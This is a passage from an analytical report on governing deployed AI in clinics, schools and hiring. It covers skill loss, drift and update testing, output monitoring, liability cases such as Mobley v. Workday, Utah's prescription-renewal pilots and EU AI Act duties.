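Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a decline in skill is not always harmful. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably handles it, and give their attention to something else. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image might spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, the decline becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

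Colonoscopy shows how much depends on when the AI is absent. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Let *q* be the share of examinations with the AI on, and suppose doctors really do lose 6 points when it is off. The clinic's overall detection rate then changes by

8.1*q* − 6(1 − *q*),

which is a gain if the AI is on in more than 43% of examinations. However, the Polish researchers suspect that doctors in the trials' comparison groups had lost skill too, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. If those doctors had already lost the 6 points, the AI adds its 8.1 points to the lower rate, the overall change is 8.1*q* − 6, and the AI has to be on in more than 74%. After the Polish centres introduced the AI, it was on in 53% of the examinations studied. At that share, the first assumption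 gives a gain of 1.5 points and the second a loss of 1.7.

Either way, the calculation favours leaving the AI on all the time and letting unaided skill fade. That would be reasonable if the AI's misses were random and it never broke down. But Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal alongside van de Sande, warn that doctors who wait for the software's markings may miss growths it doesn't recognise. Patients most need doctors to spot growths unaided in those cases, and an average detection rate can obscure these misses.

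The calculator is a weaker precedent for language models. It gives the right answer to whatever someone types, so the user mainly has to notice mistyped numbers. A language model can answer a correctly worded question wrongly, in prose that sounds just like its correct answers. Schools also kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, partly because pupils need it to learn algebra.

Some skills, such as formatting a referral letter, probably don't need protecting. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because a programmer can easily correct syntax errors, which are mistakes in the exact form of a command, with a web search or an AI query. They expect remembering syntax to matter less, but anyone who supervises AI will still need to debug and read code. An employer can draw the same distinction by listing what its reviewers have to notice and what staff must do during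 an outage, then protecting the skills those tasks require.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which more AI help lowers people's skill, sometimes by enough to reduce overall productivity. The decline follows from the assumption that AI help directly replaces human effort. Programmers who had the AI explain its code kept making an effort while using it, so the assumption needn't hold where the deployer can influence how people work.

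Trainees are the hardest case, because they often gain the most from the AI but have not yet learned the skill. In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found more growths when using the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to them first. They saw no sign that using it held the trainees back, although some of those doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after they stopped using it. A hospital that follows the recommendation could still schedule regular examinations without the AI from the first month, with an experienced colleague watching the screen for anything the trainee misses.

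## Keeping limits valid as models, users and uses change

An organisation approves an AI system on evidence about one model, used by certain people for stated tasks. The model, the users and the tasks can all change after launch, yet Premise 6 includes the claim that the arrangement stays valid over time. Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in the model, the users or the cases. According to an expert quoted by the American Medical Association, AI systems tend to degrade slowly, whereas traditional software usually either works or stops. Months may therefore pass before anyone notices the decline.

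### Why an approval goes out of date

A hospital that uses a model over the internet depends on the versions its provider offers, and providers regularly replace and retire old versions. A new version may be better on average but worse at what matters to the hospital. It may also hand over far more or far fewer cases, as Yang and Wu's comparison of three models suggests. Saint-Luc runs its model on its own server, so it decides when to replace the model. A deployer that buys a service can ask for a fixed version, but can use it only until the provider withdraws it.

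A model can become less reliable when the cases it handles change, even if the model stays the same. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model, which used patient records to predict a life-threatening reaction to infection, because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm that estimates the chance of death reminds doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. A routine check found that it had got worse, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Neither tool is a language model, but an AI scribe could have the same problem if a clinic opened a second site where most patients spoke another language.

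The way users rely on a tool may also change. Some hospitals use AI to screen medication orders and suppress alerts that seem low-risk. The editorial *When Silence Signals Safety* warns that staff may start to take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct, though it presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. Habits can change quickly. In the hospital pilot described in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, the pattern of use changed between the early survey and the end, and the median fell from 2.0 to 1.5 prompts per workday. The fall may mean little, because one survey had only 20 respondents and the other 17.

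A tool's tasks can widen without anyone deciding to widen them. In *JAMA Health Forum*, the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello called this "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she warned that vendors may be able to change an AI system significantly after an organisation adopts it, with less scrutiny than the system first received. Yasir Tarabichi, chief health AI officer at MetroHealth in Cleveland, has the same concern about tools that a hospital buys for one problem, or as part of a larger platform, and that then grow in scope (Becker's Hospital Review's *The danger of AI scope creep in healthcare*). Organisations can also expand their use of AI deliberately. WellSpan went from one AI system to 21 in five years, using explicit criteria to accept or reject each, according to the American Hospital Association.

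In March 2026, when Mello wrote her commentary on Utah's agreement with Doctronic, there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment or for publishing Doctronic's own findings, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah has since published some results and brought in outside evaluators, which answers much of that criticism, but those steps don't settle who would examine a later change to the software.

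### Listing the AI systems in use

Keeping limits valid starts with an inventory of AI systems, because a deployer can't recheck a system it doesn't know it has. A useful entry lists the product, the model version, the approved tasks and users, the permissions, and the person responsible. It also includes the evidence behind the approval, the date of the next review, and how to switch the system off.

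Many health systems have a committee before they have such a list. Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) reports a survey of 51 healthcare organisations by the foundation of CHIME, an association of health technology executives. Of these, 84% had an AI governance committee, but only 59% had a formal, documented process requiring approval before AI was deployed.

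Five of the 51 organisations in the survey used automated product monitoring to detect AI capabilities. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, reports this more broadly, writing that only 10% of US health systems keep an automated inventory of their AI tools. The other 46 organisations may still have kept good inventories by hand. The sample is also small, and Censinet sells risk management software. But about half of the organisations relied on informal discovery, and about half on vendors' release notes, which suggests that many could easily miss an AI feature added to software they already own.

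Two other surveys found that AI governance was often incomplete. In one reported by the Advisory Board (2025), 29% of respondents had implemented and enforced policies on AI inventories, sign-off and the origins of their models, while 48% were still drafting their AI policies. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, surveyed 233 health system leaders in 2025 and rated 18% of the systems as having a mature AI programme.

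Staff also use tools that nobody has approved. If a nurse pastes a discharge letter into the chatbot on her phone to translate it, the hospital's permissions don't apply, no one has tested the translation, and the hospital has no record of it. The hospital can block known chatbots on its network and check expense claims for subscriptions, but neither covers a personal phone. It will probably learn more from an anonymous survey of which tools staff use and why. If ten nurses report translating letters this way, the hospital knows they need an approved translation tool.

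Very strict rules can make unapproved use worse. Davis argues that if an academic hospital governs research and teaching as tightly as patient care, researchers and teachers will work around the rules. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, staff wanted the AI tools at work that they already had at home, so Emory gave them secure access to leading models (Becker's Hospital Review). Such access removes one reason to use a private account, though staff still have to know which tasks the approved service covers.

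### Testing a system before staff depend on it

In a silent trial, the deployer runs the system on real cases and records its outputs without showing them to staff. The deployer can then compare the outputs with what staff decided and what happened afterwards. At Penda's clinics, the software ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so researchers could see how often its red alerts would have gone unresolved. A school could run distress alerts silently for a month to learn how many to expect before asking a counsellor to answer them.

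A silent trial can't show how people respond to the outputs. It also works poorly for a chatbot, because a user's second question depends on the first answer. It raises an ethical problem too, since a hidden output may correctly warn of a danger that staff have missed. The deployer can authorize someone outside the ward to read the most serious warnings each day and intervene. This makes the trial less silent, but a patient is less likely to die because a warning was hidden.

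The deployer also needs to test the system on its own cases. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that Epic's sepsis model missed about two thirds of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their data predated the pandemic, so the tool was already performing badly there before COVID-19 changed the patients. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises organisations to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they evaluated bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the place where staff will use it.

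### Rerunning the tests after an update

A deployer can compare the old and new versions of a system by running both on a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. Saint-Luc's team tests each proposed model on a set of medical exam questions and on its own standard tasks. Griot and colleagues report that physicians who represent their specialties then use the model in real clinical work for a period that depends on the size of the change. The hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release the model to everyone or reject it. The team also records which version produced each answer, so it can trace a later complaint to the right model.

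An update can change which cases an assistant fails without changing its total score. Suppose the old and new versions of an AI scribe each fail 10 of 200 test cases. If the old version's failures were scattered but eight of the new version's involve children, the clinic shouldn't use the update in paediatrics. The clinic therefore has to compare the results case by case. It should also run each case several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

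Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes reusing the same labelled test data to recheck medical AI devices, at longer and longer intervals if the results stay stable. This would cut costs for health systems. But old test cases can reveal only changes in the software. If the patients have changed, the software can pass the same test every year while its advice gets worse, so the deployer also has to add recent cases.

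### Agreeing on updates in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a company may need a new review before it significantly changes an authorised device. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that reads scans might plan to retrain it for a new scanner and release the update only if it still detects at least a stated share of tumours.

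This works well for a program that does one task and whose maker controls every update. A company that builds a device on someone else's general-purpose model has less control, because the model's provider may replace it on its own schedule. The replacement can alter every answer the device gives, so it is hard to describe in advance as a specific change. The company could still keep the device on one version of the model and plan for that version's replacement, if the task is narrow enough to test thoroughly. For an assistant that answers any question a doctor types, no practical set of tests could justify accepting all future models in advance.

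Most AI assistants in schools and offices aren't medical devices, so these plans don't apply to them. But a deployer can use the same idea in its own rules or contract. A school might accept any update to its homework helper as long as the helper still withholds the answer in at least 97 of 100 test conversations and forwards all 20 test messages about distress. The school would have to decide separately on any new function, such as remembering pupils between sessions, however good the test results were.

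The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's rules covering software throughout its life create barriers to entry and concentrate the market. If that is right, hospitals may get better-documented updates but have fewer alternatives if they want to switch vendors.

### Checking outputs during routine use

In 2024, 79% of surveyed US hospitals with predictive AI, which calculates risks such as readmission, evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch. Only 58% did so for all or most of them, and 18% of respondents didn't know (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Language models are harder to monitor because a hospital can compare a predicted readmission with whether the patient came back, but no later event reveals that a summary left something out.

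Asking users to rate answers is easy, but ratings soon dwindle. In Saint-Luc's pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. After the assistant opened to the whole hospital, staff gave 190 ratings in five months, covering fewer than 1% of replies. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew researchers were watching them. If 2% of 20,000 replies were wrong and staff rated 1% of the wrong ones, the team would hear about only four of the 400 errors. Users may be more likely to report obvious mistakes, but they can't report omissions they haven't noticed.

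Griot and colleagues suggest checking a systematic sample of conversations instead. Suppose a clinic's tests before launch found serious errors in 2% of its scribe's notes. Each month, a doctor compares 50 randomly chosen notes with their recordings, and the clinic pauses the scribe if four or more contain a serious error. If errors occur independently and the doctor catches them all, the rule works as follows.

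| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a pause in any month | Chance of at least one pause in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as at launch | 2% | 19% |
| 4% | 14% | 83% |
| 10% | 75% | Almost 100% |

The clinic would probably discover a collapse in quality within a month or two. If the error rate only doubled, the scribe would run for about seven months on average before the rule paused it. The clinic could lower the threshold to three errors, but it would then more often pause a scribe that was working well.

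A second language model can check far more outputs than a doctor can. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of this method. In studies that compared the model's judgements with those of human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. The checking model can also share the weaknesses of the model it checks, and it may favour long or fluent answers. The clinic can use it to select suspicious notes for a doctor to read, but the doctor still needs to read a random sample to find errors that both models miss.

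Accurate notes don't show whether doctors still read them, so the clinic should periodically repeat its test with planted errors. Another check is to sort conversations by purpose, which Saint-Luc's team had the model do using only the title and the user's first message. If requests for diagnosis grew from a tenth of conversations to a third, the hospital would know that the assistant's role had changed, even if every answer was good. It could then approve the wider role or restrict it.

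Deployers will learn of some failures only through incident reports. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend treating unsafe AI recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update like other patient safety events. They also want organisations to share reports confidentially with an independent body that conceals who sent them. If ten clinics reported the same strange dose, that body would see a pattern in what a single clinic might dismiss as a fluke. But reporting is voluntary, so it may dwindle, as the ratings at Saint-Luc did.

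These checks protect people only if a bad result leads to action. Before launch, the deployer should decide which results stop the system, who can stop it without asking permission, and how staff will work while it is off. A hospital that has let its staff forget how to work without the system may keep running it even when it is faulty.

### Central and delegated approval

Someone has to decide whether a change needs a new approval. CommonSpirit leaves this to a central committee of 25 people from areas including technology, clinical care, ethics and finance. The committee has real power. During contract talks, CommonSpirit dropped an AI scribe vendor that couldn't meet its requirements on patient data, the American Hospital Association reports. A central committee can also apply one standard everywhere and notice when two departments are buying the same thing.

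Its disadvantage is the workload. CommonSpirit tracks 260 AI tools. If each needed one full review a year and had four updates that required a decision, the committee would face 25 items a week. Nabile Safdar, Emory's chief AI officer, warns that a single committee can become a "choke point". Emory encourages specialties and departments to set up their own governance and escalate proposals that involve agents, conflicts of interest, unauthorised AI or AI that acts autonomously towards patients. Intermountain also spreads the work. Teams in each area aim to decide on an idea within 30 days, and every board committee has AI in its remit.

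Delegation puts the decision near people who understand the work, but it relies on them to recognise when to escalate. The triggers Safdar described concern the kind of use and don't cover changes to a tool already approved, so a department could follow them all and still accept a new model without telling anyone. Emory's approach would be stronger with triggers for a new model, a new group of users and a new task, and with a central inventory of what each department has approved.

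### What a small clinic or school can do

Small organisations have less capacity for this work. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those belonging to a group were more likely to evaluate predictive AI locally for accuracy and bias. The Advisory Board reports that small hospitals also spend a smaller share of their IT safety budgets on AI governance than large ones.

CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, wrote their guidance for organisations of all sizes, announced on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance doesn't require a separate AI team and suggests using existing safety and compliance structures where possible. Organisations should check tools that inform clinical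 decisions more often than those that help with administration. They should also agree with vendors on who monitors what and how they will learn of changes that call for an unplanned check.

This advice is realistic for a small clinic, but it leaves open the hardest details, namely how many cases to test and what result should make a clinic stop using a tool. The guidance also allows a clinic to rely on the vendor's monitoring dashboard, but the vendor then supplies the evidence about its own product. The Joint Commission's voluntary certification, launched in 2026, doesn't solve this problem because, as 24x7 notes, it assesses how an organisation uses AI and doesn't certify individual products.

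A primary school with two AI tools could manage with a one-page inventory and one responsible teacher. The contract should require the provider to announce model changes beforehand. The teacher could write 30 test conversations, rerun them after each change and read a few real ones every week. If all 30 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, so the tests would catch only a serious deterioration. Ten schools using the same product could pool their tests to lower that upper bound to 1%, and each could add a few cases for its own pupils.

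If a clinic or school can't spare anyone even for that, it should use AI only where the person receiving the output will notice mistakes and can easily correct them. For example, a teacher can find and fix mistakes in a quiz on a book she knows well, but a parent can't do the same with a translated letter about her child's medicine.

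## Who answers when a deployed AI does harm

Even if a clinic or school retests its AI after every update, the AI will sometimes harm someone. The other part of premise 6 is that someone is accountable when this happens.

Accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for what an AI system did. It includes a duty to tell the affected person what happened and why, legal liability to pay compensation or a penalty, and the power to reverse a decision or to change or stop the system.

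The power to reverse a harmful AI decision, explain it and order compensation may lie with different parties. Suppose hiring software rejects a nurse because it misreads a gap in her CV. The recruiter can reopen her application, but only the software's provider can explain the score and repair the software. A court may order either of them to pay her, years after the hospital has filled the post.

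An AI agent can't answer for harm, because it has no assets to compensate a patient and loses nothing if the hospital dismisses it. The World Economic Forum's *Digital labour ethics* urges executives to treat AI agents as labour that the organisation trains and holds accountable, but its more useful demand is that an organisation be able to explain how and why AI influenced a decision about a customer, employee or citizen.

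### Who could have prevented the harm

A common principle is that whoever can prevent a harm should be responsible for it. Where several parties could prevent it, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi favoured holding the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning the one who could do so at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to take the precaution.

The provider is usually best placed to answer for faults that are the same in every deployment. Suppose a thorough bias test costs $200,000 and 500 employers use the same hiring software. If the provider runs the test once, the cost is $400 per employer. Separate tests would cost the employers $100 million in total, and most would probably not run one.

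The deployer controls the task, the permissions and the staffing. A provider can't stop a hospital from giving an AI scribe's drafts to a doctor who never saw the patient, so the hospital should answer for the mistakes that follow.

A professional sees the individual case, so a doctor who signs a note that names the wrong leg could have prevented the error in seconds. But if her schedule leaves no time to look for omissions, the hospital is better placed to prevent them.

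Users are the least able to prevent harm. A patient can answer questions truthfully, but a job applicant may not know that software read her application. Users have more control when they write the request and judge the answer themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist prompted ChatGPT and recognised within about an hour and a half that its output was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the defamation suit that followed. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) treats the journalist as having kept the power to decide.

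Responsibility is hardest to assign when several parties could each have prevented the harm. An applicant may lose a job to a biased ranking only because the provider didn't test it, the employer didn't compare outcomes and the recruiter stopped reading after ten names. If the law makes only the employer pay, the provider has less reason to test. Courts can instead hold more than one party liable and let them divide the damages.

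### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human is blamed for a failure they had little control over, while the technology and its maker keep their reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the errors of operators or pilots and gave less attention to how the automation had shaped what those people could see and do.

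A hospital can create a moral crumple zone by making a doctor responsible for every AI draft and then giving her ten minutes to check 40 of them. This arrangement puts the blame on her without making the drafts any safer.

The best argument for professional liability is that it gives professionals a reason to review an AI's output carefully. A doctor who could lose her licence is less likely to sign off on something she hasn't read. The patient also knows who she is, but may not know which company built the model. The argument holds when the doctor can respond to the risk by reading more slowly or refusing to use the tool. If her manager allows neither, liability gives her more to worry about without making the patient safer.

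Deployers can test human review by planting errors, and the results would also help decide who answers for a missed error. If most reviewers catch a certain kind of error under normal working conditions and one doctor misses it, she was probably careless. If most reviewers miss it, the hospital should answer, because it relied on a check that didn't work. But a bad test result could become evidence against the hospital, which gives it a reason not to test. A regulator or insurer could counter this by requiring the test.

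### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, and he concluded that no person had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

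The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Federal law makes mainly employers responsible for avoiding this, so Mobley first had to show that the law could apply to a software company. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

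However, she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. An agent here is anyone who acts on another's behalf, and the discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. By contrast, a company that sells a spreadsheet would not become an agent just because an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40. She ruled this way partly to avoid gaps in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Otherwise, an employer could blame the software while the provider blamed the employer.

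In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That figure counts applications, not people, and doesn't show how many were treated unfairly. In July 2025, Lin added to the case the features that recommend candidates for recruiters to review, which came from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. According to Chang, Workday can leave an employer out of the case only if it shows that the employer got no AI scores or rankings, or didn't rely on the AI features when screening.

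Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The district court did not accept the argument, and in March Workday asked to appeal before the case went any further.

The latest ruling, on June 22, 2026, mostly went against Workday. Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She also let them argue that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss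 AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that Workday's tools consider only job qualifications and make no hiring decisions, and that customers keep full control. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years. At that stage, a judge can decide it without a trial.

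### How much of the decision the provider makes

Chang proposes that a provider's liability depend on how much its software determines the outcome. A provider whose software rejects applicants before anyone reads their files would be an agent, while one that supplies a database without scores would not. If the software makes recommendations, the provider's status would depend on whether recruiters exercise judgement. If they could reject a recommendation but almost never do, the provider would be an agent. An employer that downloads an openly released model and runs it alone would itself be liable, because it has delegated nothing to the model's publisher.

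This test has a legal difficulty because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it serves, and employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that the law requires only a right to control, which employers keep because they can end the contract, change the settings, audit the results and override individual rejections. That may satisfy the legal definition, but it gives employers little practical control, since an employer that can't see why the software rejected 5,000 people doesn't know which rejections to override.

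The test also makes a provider's liability depend on recruiters it doesn't employ. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the provider designs the screen they use. The provider can record how often recruiters overrule the software, show them a sample of rejected applicants and warn an employer whose recruiters never overrule it.

Providers may object that such liability would severely damage the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced this liability for decades. But an agency usually knows the job it is filling, while Workday has more than 10,000 customers with their own criteria. A provider could reasonably answer for how its scores affect different groups in general, and an employer for any criterion it added.

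Holding the provider liable wouldn't release the employer. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Fisher Phillips warns employers that a vendor's tool can expose them to claims if it disproportionately rejects protected groups. Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases and more private and state ones. The federal employment discrimination agency withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April told agencies to give disparate impact low priority. In October 2025, by contrast, California's regulations extended the definition of an employer's agent to those who carry out the employer's traditional functions through automated systems.

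Applicants who sued another provider, Eightfold AI, in January 2026 relied instead on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute certain reports about them. If the Act covers Eightfold's assessments, applicants could demand an explanation and a correction without first proving discrimination.

### Audits and notices in New York City and Colorado

A lawsuit comes after the harm, but New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is meant to expose bias earlier. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor examine the tools for bias every year. The employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

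The auditor compares selection rates. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it wouldn't have tested Mobley's claims about age and disability.

The law also applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers are the first to assess whether theirs does. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office judged the city's enforcement ineffective. Its auditors found many more potential violations than city staff had found at the same companies. The city relied heavily on complaints, but applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

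Colorado tried to impose broader duties with a 2024 AI law that required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, education, healthcare and other important matters. Deployers would have had to assess the impact of their systems, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, while they negotiated changes. The duties and dates may have changed since, so an employer in Colorado would need to check which ones now apply before relying on a summary of the 2024 text.

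### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act divides the work between provider and deployer more explicitly. Besides assigning oversight to competent people, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents
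- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using it at work
- tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

These duties mostly follow the principle of prevention. An employer can't retrain the model, but it can notice that the software rejects nearly everyone from one training college and stop using it. If the employer changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, Article 25 gives the employer the provider's duties as well. This would matter to a company that used a general chatbot to rank candidates.

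Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Regulators can fine deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. But fines go to public funds, and a rejected applicant who wants compensation has to use other laws. As with the other high-risk rules, employers and schools have until December 2027 to comply.

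### Who pays if an AI renewal injures a patient in Utah

Utah had to settle some of these questions before Doctronic's software renewed its first prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspended some licensing rules for Doctronic, but its agreement with the company leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact. Doctronic must also cover claims against the office and the state's licensing division that arise from the company's work.

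The two bodies that permitted the experiment therefore have little financial reason to stop it, although they can. But if taxpayers had to compensate patients, officials might refuse even a well-designed trial, and the public would carry the risk while the company kept the profits.

Utah's promise not to discipline a physician merely for being named on a renewal partly protects her from becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system she had little control over, but a patient could still sue her. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that her name ensures an accountable practitioner is behind every order. Once Doctronic moves to reviewing only a sample of orders, however, she may never have seen the one that caused harm. The patient would have to persuade a court that she or the company had failed to take proper care. Sheppard Mullin's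 *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the malpractice rules for such decisions as unsettled and advises healthcare providers to assess their own legal exposure.

According to the National Law Review, healthcare providers who break Utah's AI Policy Act can't escape responsibility by blaming the AI or its manufacturer.

The office also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI-related risks, or to insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. They may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use, as Doctronic once did. The office says the insurance requirement comes from its agreements, but the Doctronic agreement signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause. Self-insurance is also a weak guarantee, because the company pays claims from its own money. If a company has $2 million and a court awards patients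 $5 million, the patients lose the other $3 million.

Utah could have made compensation easier to obtain. State law allows these agreements to include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The Doctronic agreement does not provide for any, so a patient who can't reach a settlement has to sue.

The agreements for the three pilots announced in October 2026 are clearer in some respects. Holland & Knight says they suspend only specified state enforcement, give no protection from liability and leave the professional standard of care unchanged. Nolla's acne prescriptions must show that AI initiated them and name the overseeing prescriber, so a pharmacist or investigator knows whom to ask. Nolla can move to lighter review only if its prescriptions match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no case that required immediate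 escalation. The office has also tightened Doctronic's agreement, so that advance review can end for a group of medicines only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

The medical board's position shows that those with the expertise may lack the power to correct problems. When the board called for suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce reminded it that its role was advisory. The board has since formed a working group that reviews proposals and meets regularly with the AI office, but it still can't stop a pilot. The AI office can, but its mandate is to foster innovation as well as protect the public. Giving the board a veto wouldn't make the decision neutral, because physicians have their own interest in who may prescribe. An outside evaluator with the power to pause a pilot for a few weeks would be more independent of both the office and the board.

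### The Los Angeles school chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to help pupils and parents find schoolwork, grades and other services. The start-up AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. Within about three months the company had furloughed most of its staff, and the district had switched the chatbot off. AllHere then went bankrupt. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

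The district had paid about $3 million, so the public bore much of the loss, along with AllHere's investors. Pupils and parents lost a service that the district had promoted heavily. No wrong answer from the chatbot caused this, and better human review wouldn't have prevented it. The district could have reduced its loss by paying in smaller stages as the product was shown to work, and by checking whether the company had enough money to last the contract, since a customer with a legal right to recover money can get little from a company that has none.

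### What contracts, notices, appeals and insurance can do

A contract can divide the cost of harm between provider and deployer through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. For example, a provider might pay for claims caused by its model, while an employer pays for claims caused by its own settings. Chang argues that indemnities let companies share the risk after the law has decided who answers to the victim. A job applicant harmed by the AI never signed the contract, so it shouldn't reduce what she can claim. Small deployers have little bargaining power, but a school that can't negotiate an indemnity can still insist on access to logs, notice of model changes and the return of its data if the provider fails.

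A notice that a system is in use, with someone to contact, is most useful when it arrives in time for people to act. If a disability explains a gap in an applicant's CV, a message that the software flagged the gap and that she has a week to explain it might help her, whereas "We may use automated tools" on page nine of the application form doesn't. But telling people about a risk doesn't transfer responsibility for it to them, especially if refusing the system means giving up the job or the treatment.

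An appeal can correct a decision in time to matter if it reaches someone with the authority to reverse it. But appeals mainly help the people who file them. Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If 5% appeal and half of those appeals succeed, 25 people get another chance, leaving 975 wrongly rejected. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the employer should therefore look for the same error in other cases and reopen those applications without waiting for more complaints.

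Insurance can compensate a victim when the responsible company can't. An insurer can also charge less to a clinic that tests its reviewers, or refuse to cover a use that nobody has tested. But a policy written for human malpractice may exclude decisions that software makes alone, and a company that pays nothing towards a claim has less reason to prevent the next one. A clinic should get written confirmation that its policy covers its specific use of AI, including claims over output that no clinician saw, and should pay a share of each claim itself.

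## What is gained within the limits and what the limits cost

Insurance, testing, review and record-keeping all take money or staff time, and a deployer pays for most of them whether or not the AI proves useful. Premise 7 is that the value the AI can still provide within the limits exceeds the cost of the arrangement. To check this, a deployer first has to decide what counts as value.

### Value, use, satisfaction and time saved

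An AI system is valuable for the outcomes it improves. In a clinic, the main outcome is patients' health. In a school, it is what pupils can do on their own, and in a company, it is finished work that somebody uses. Staff well-being also counts, because being less exhausted is good for a doctor even if patients notice no difference.

Organisations report usage, satisfaction or time saved more often than outcomes, because logs and surveys provide those figures within weeks. All three can look good even when the outcome doesn't improve. For example, the Turkish pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did far better in practice sessions but worse in the exam.

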